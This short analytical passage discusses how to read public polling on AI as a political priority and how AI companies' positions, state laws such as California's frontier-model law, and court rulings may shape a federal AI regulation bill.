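In polls, the share of people who make AI a priority deserves more attention than the share who want regulation, because the second is already large. If Navigator's figure has fallen back to about 11%, its August level, in spring 2027, the campaign probably caused most of the rise before the midterms. The gap between the parties also matters because a bill needs Republican votes. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) found few high-quality studies that track opinion over time, so it is safer to follow one pollster's question than to compare several pollsters' results.

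AI companies' positions may be the earliest sign of coming regulation. California passed its law on frontier models after some developers accepted a milder bill. A federal bill that companies back is more likely to pass, but less likely to require much that they don't already do. Companies that face many different state AI laws have a reason to accept a single federal one. Court rulings that uphold the state laws could strengthen that reason, while rulings that strike them down would remove much of it.
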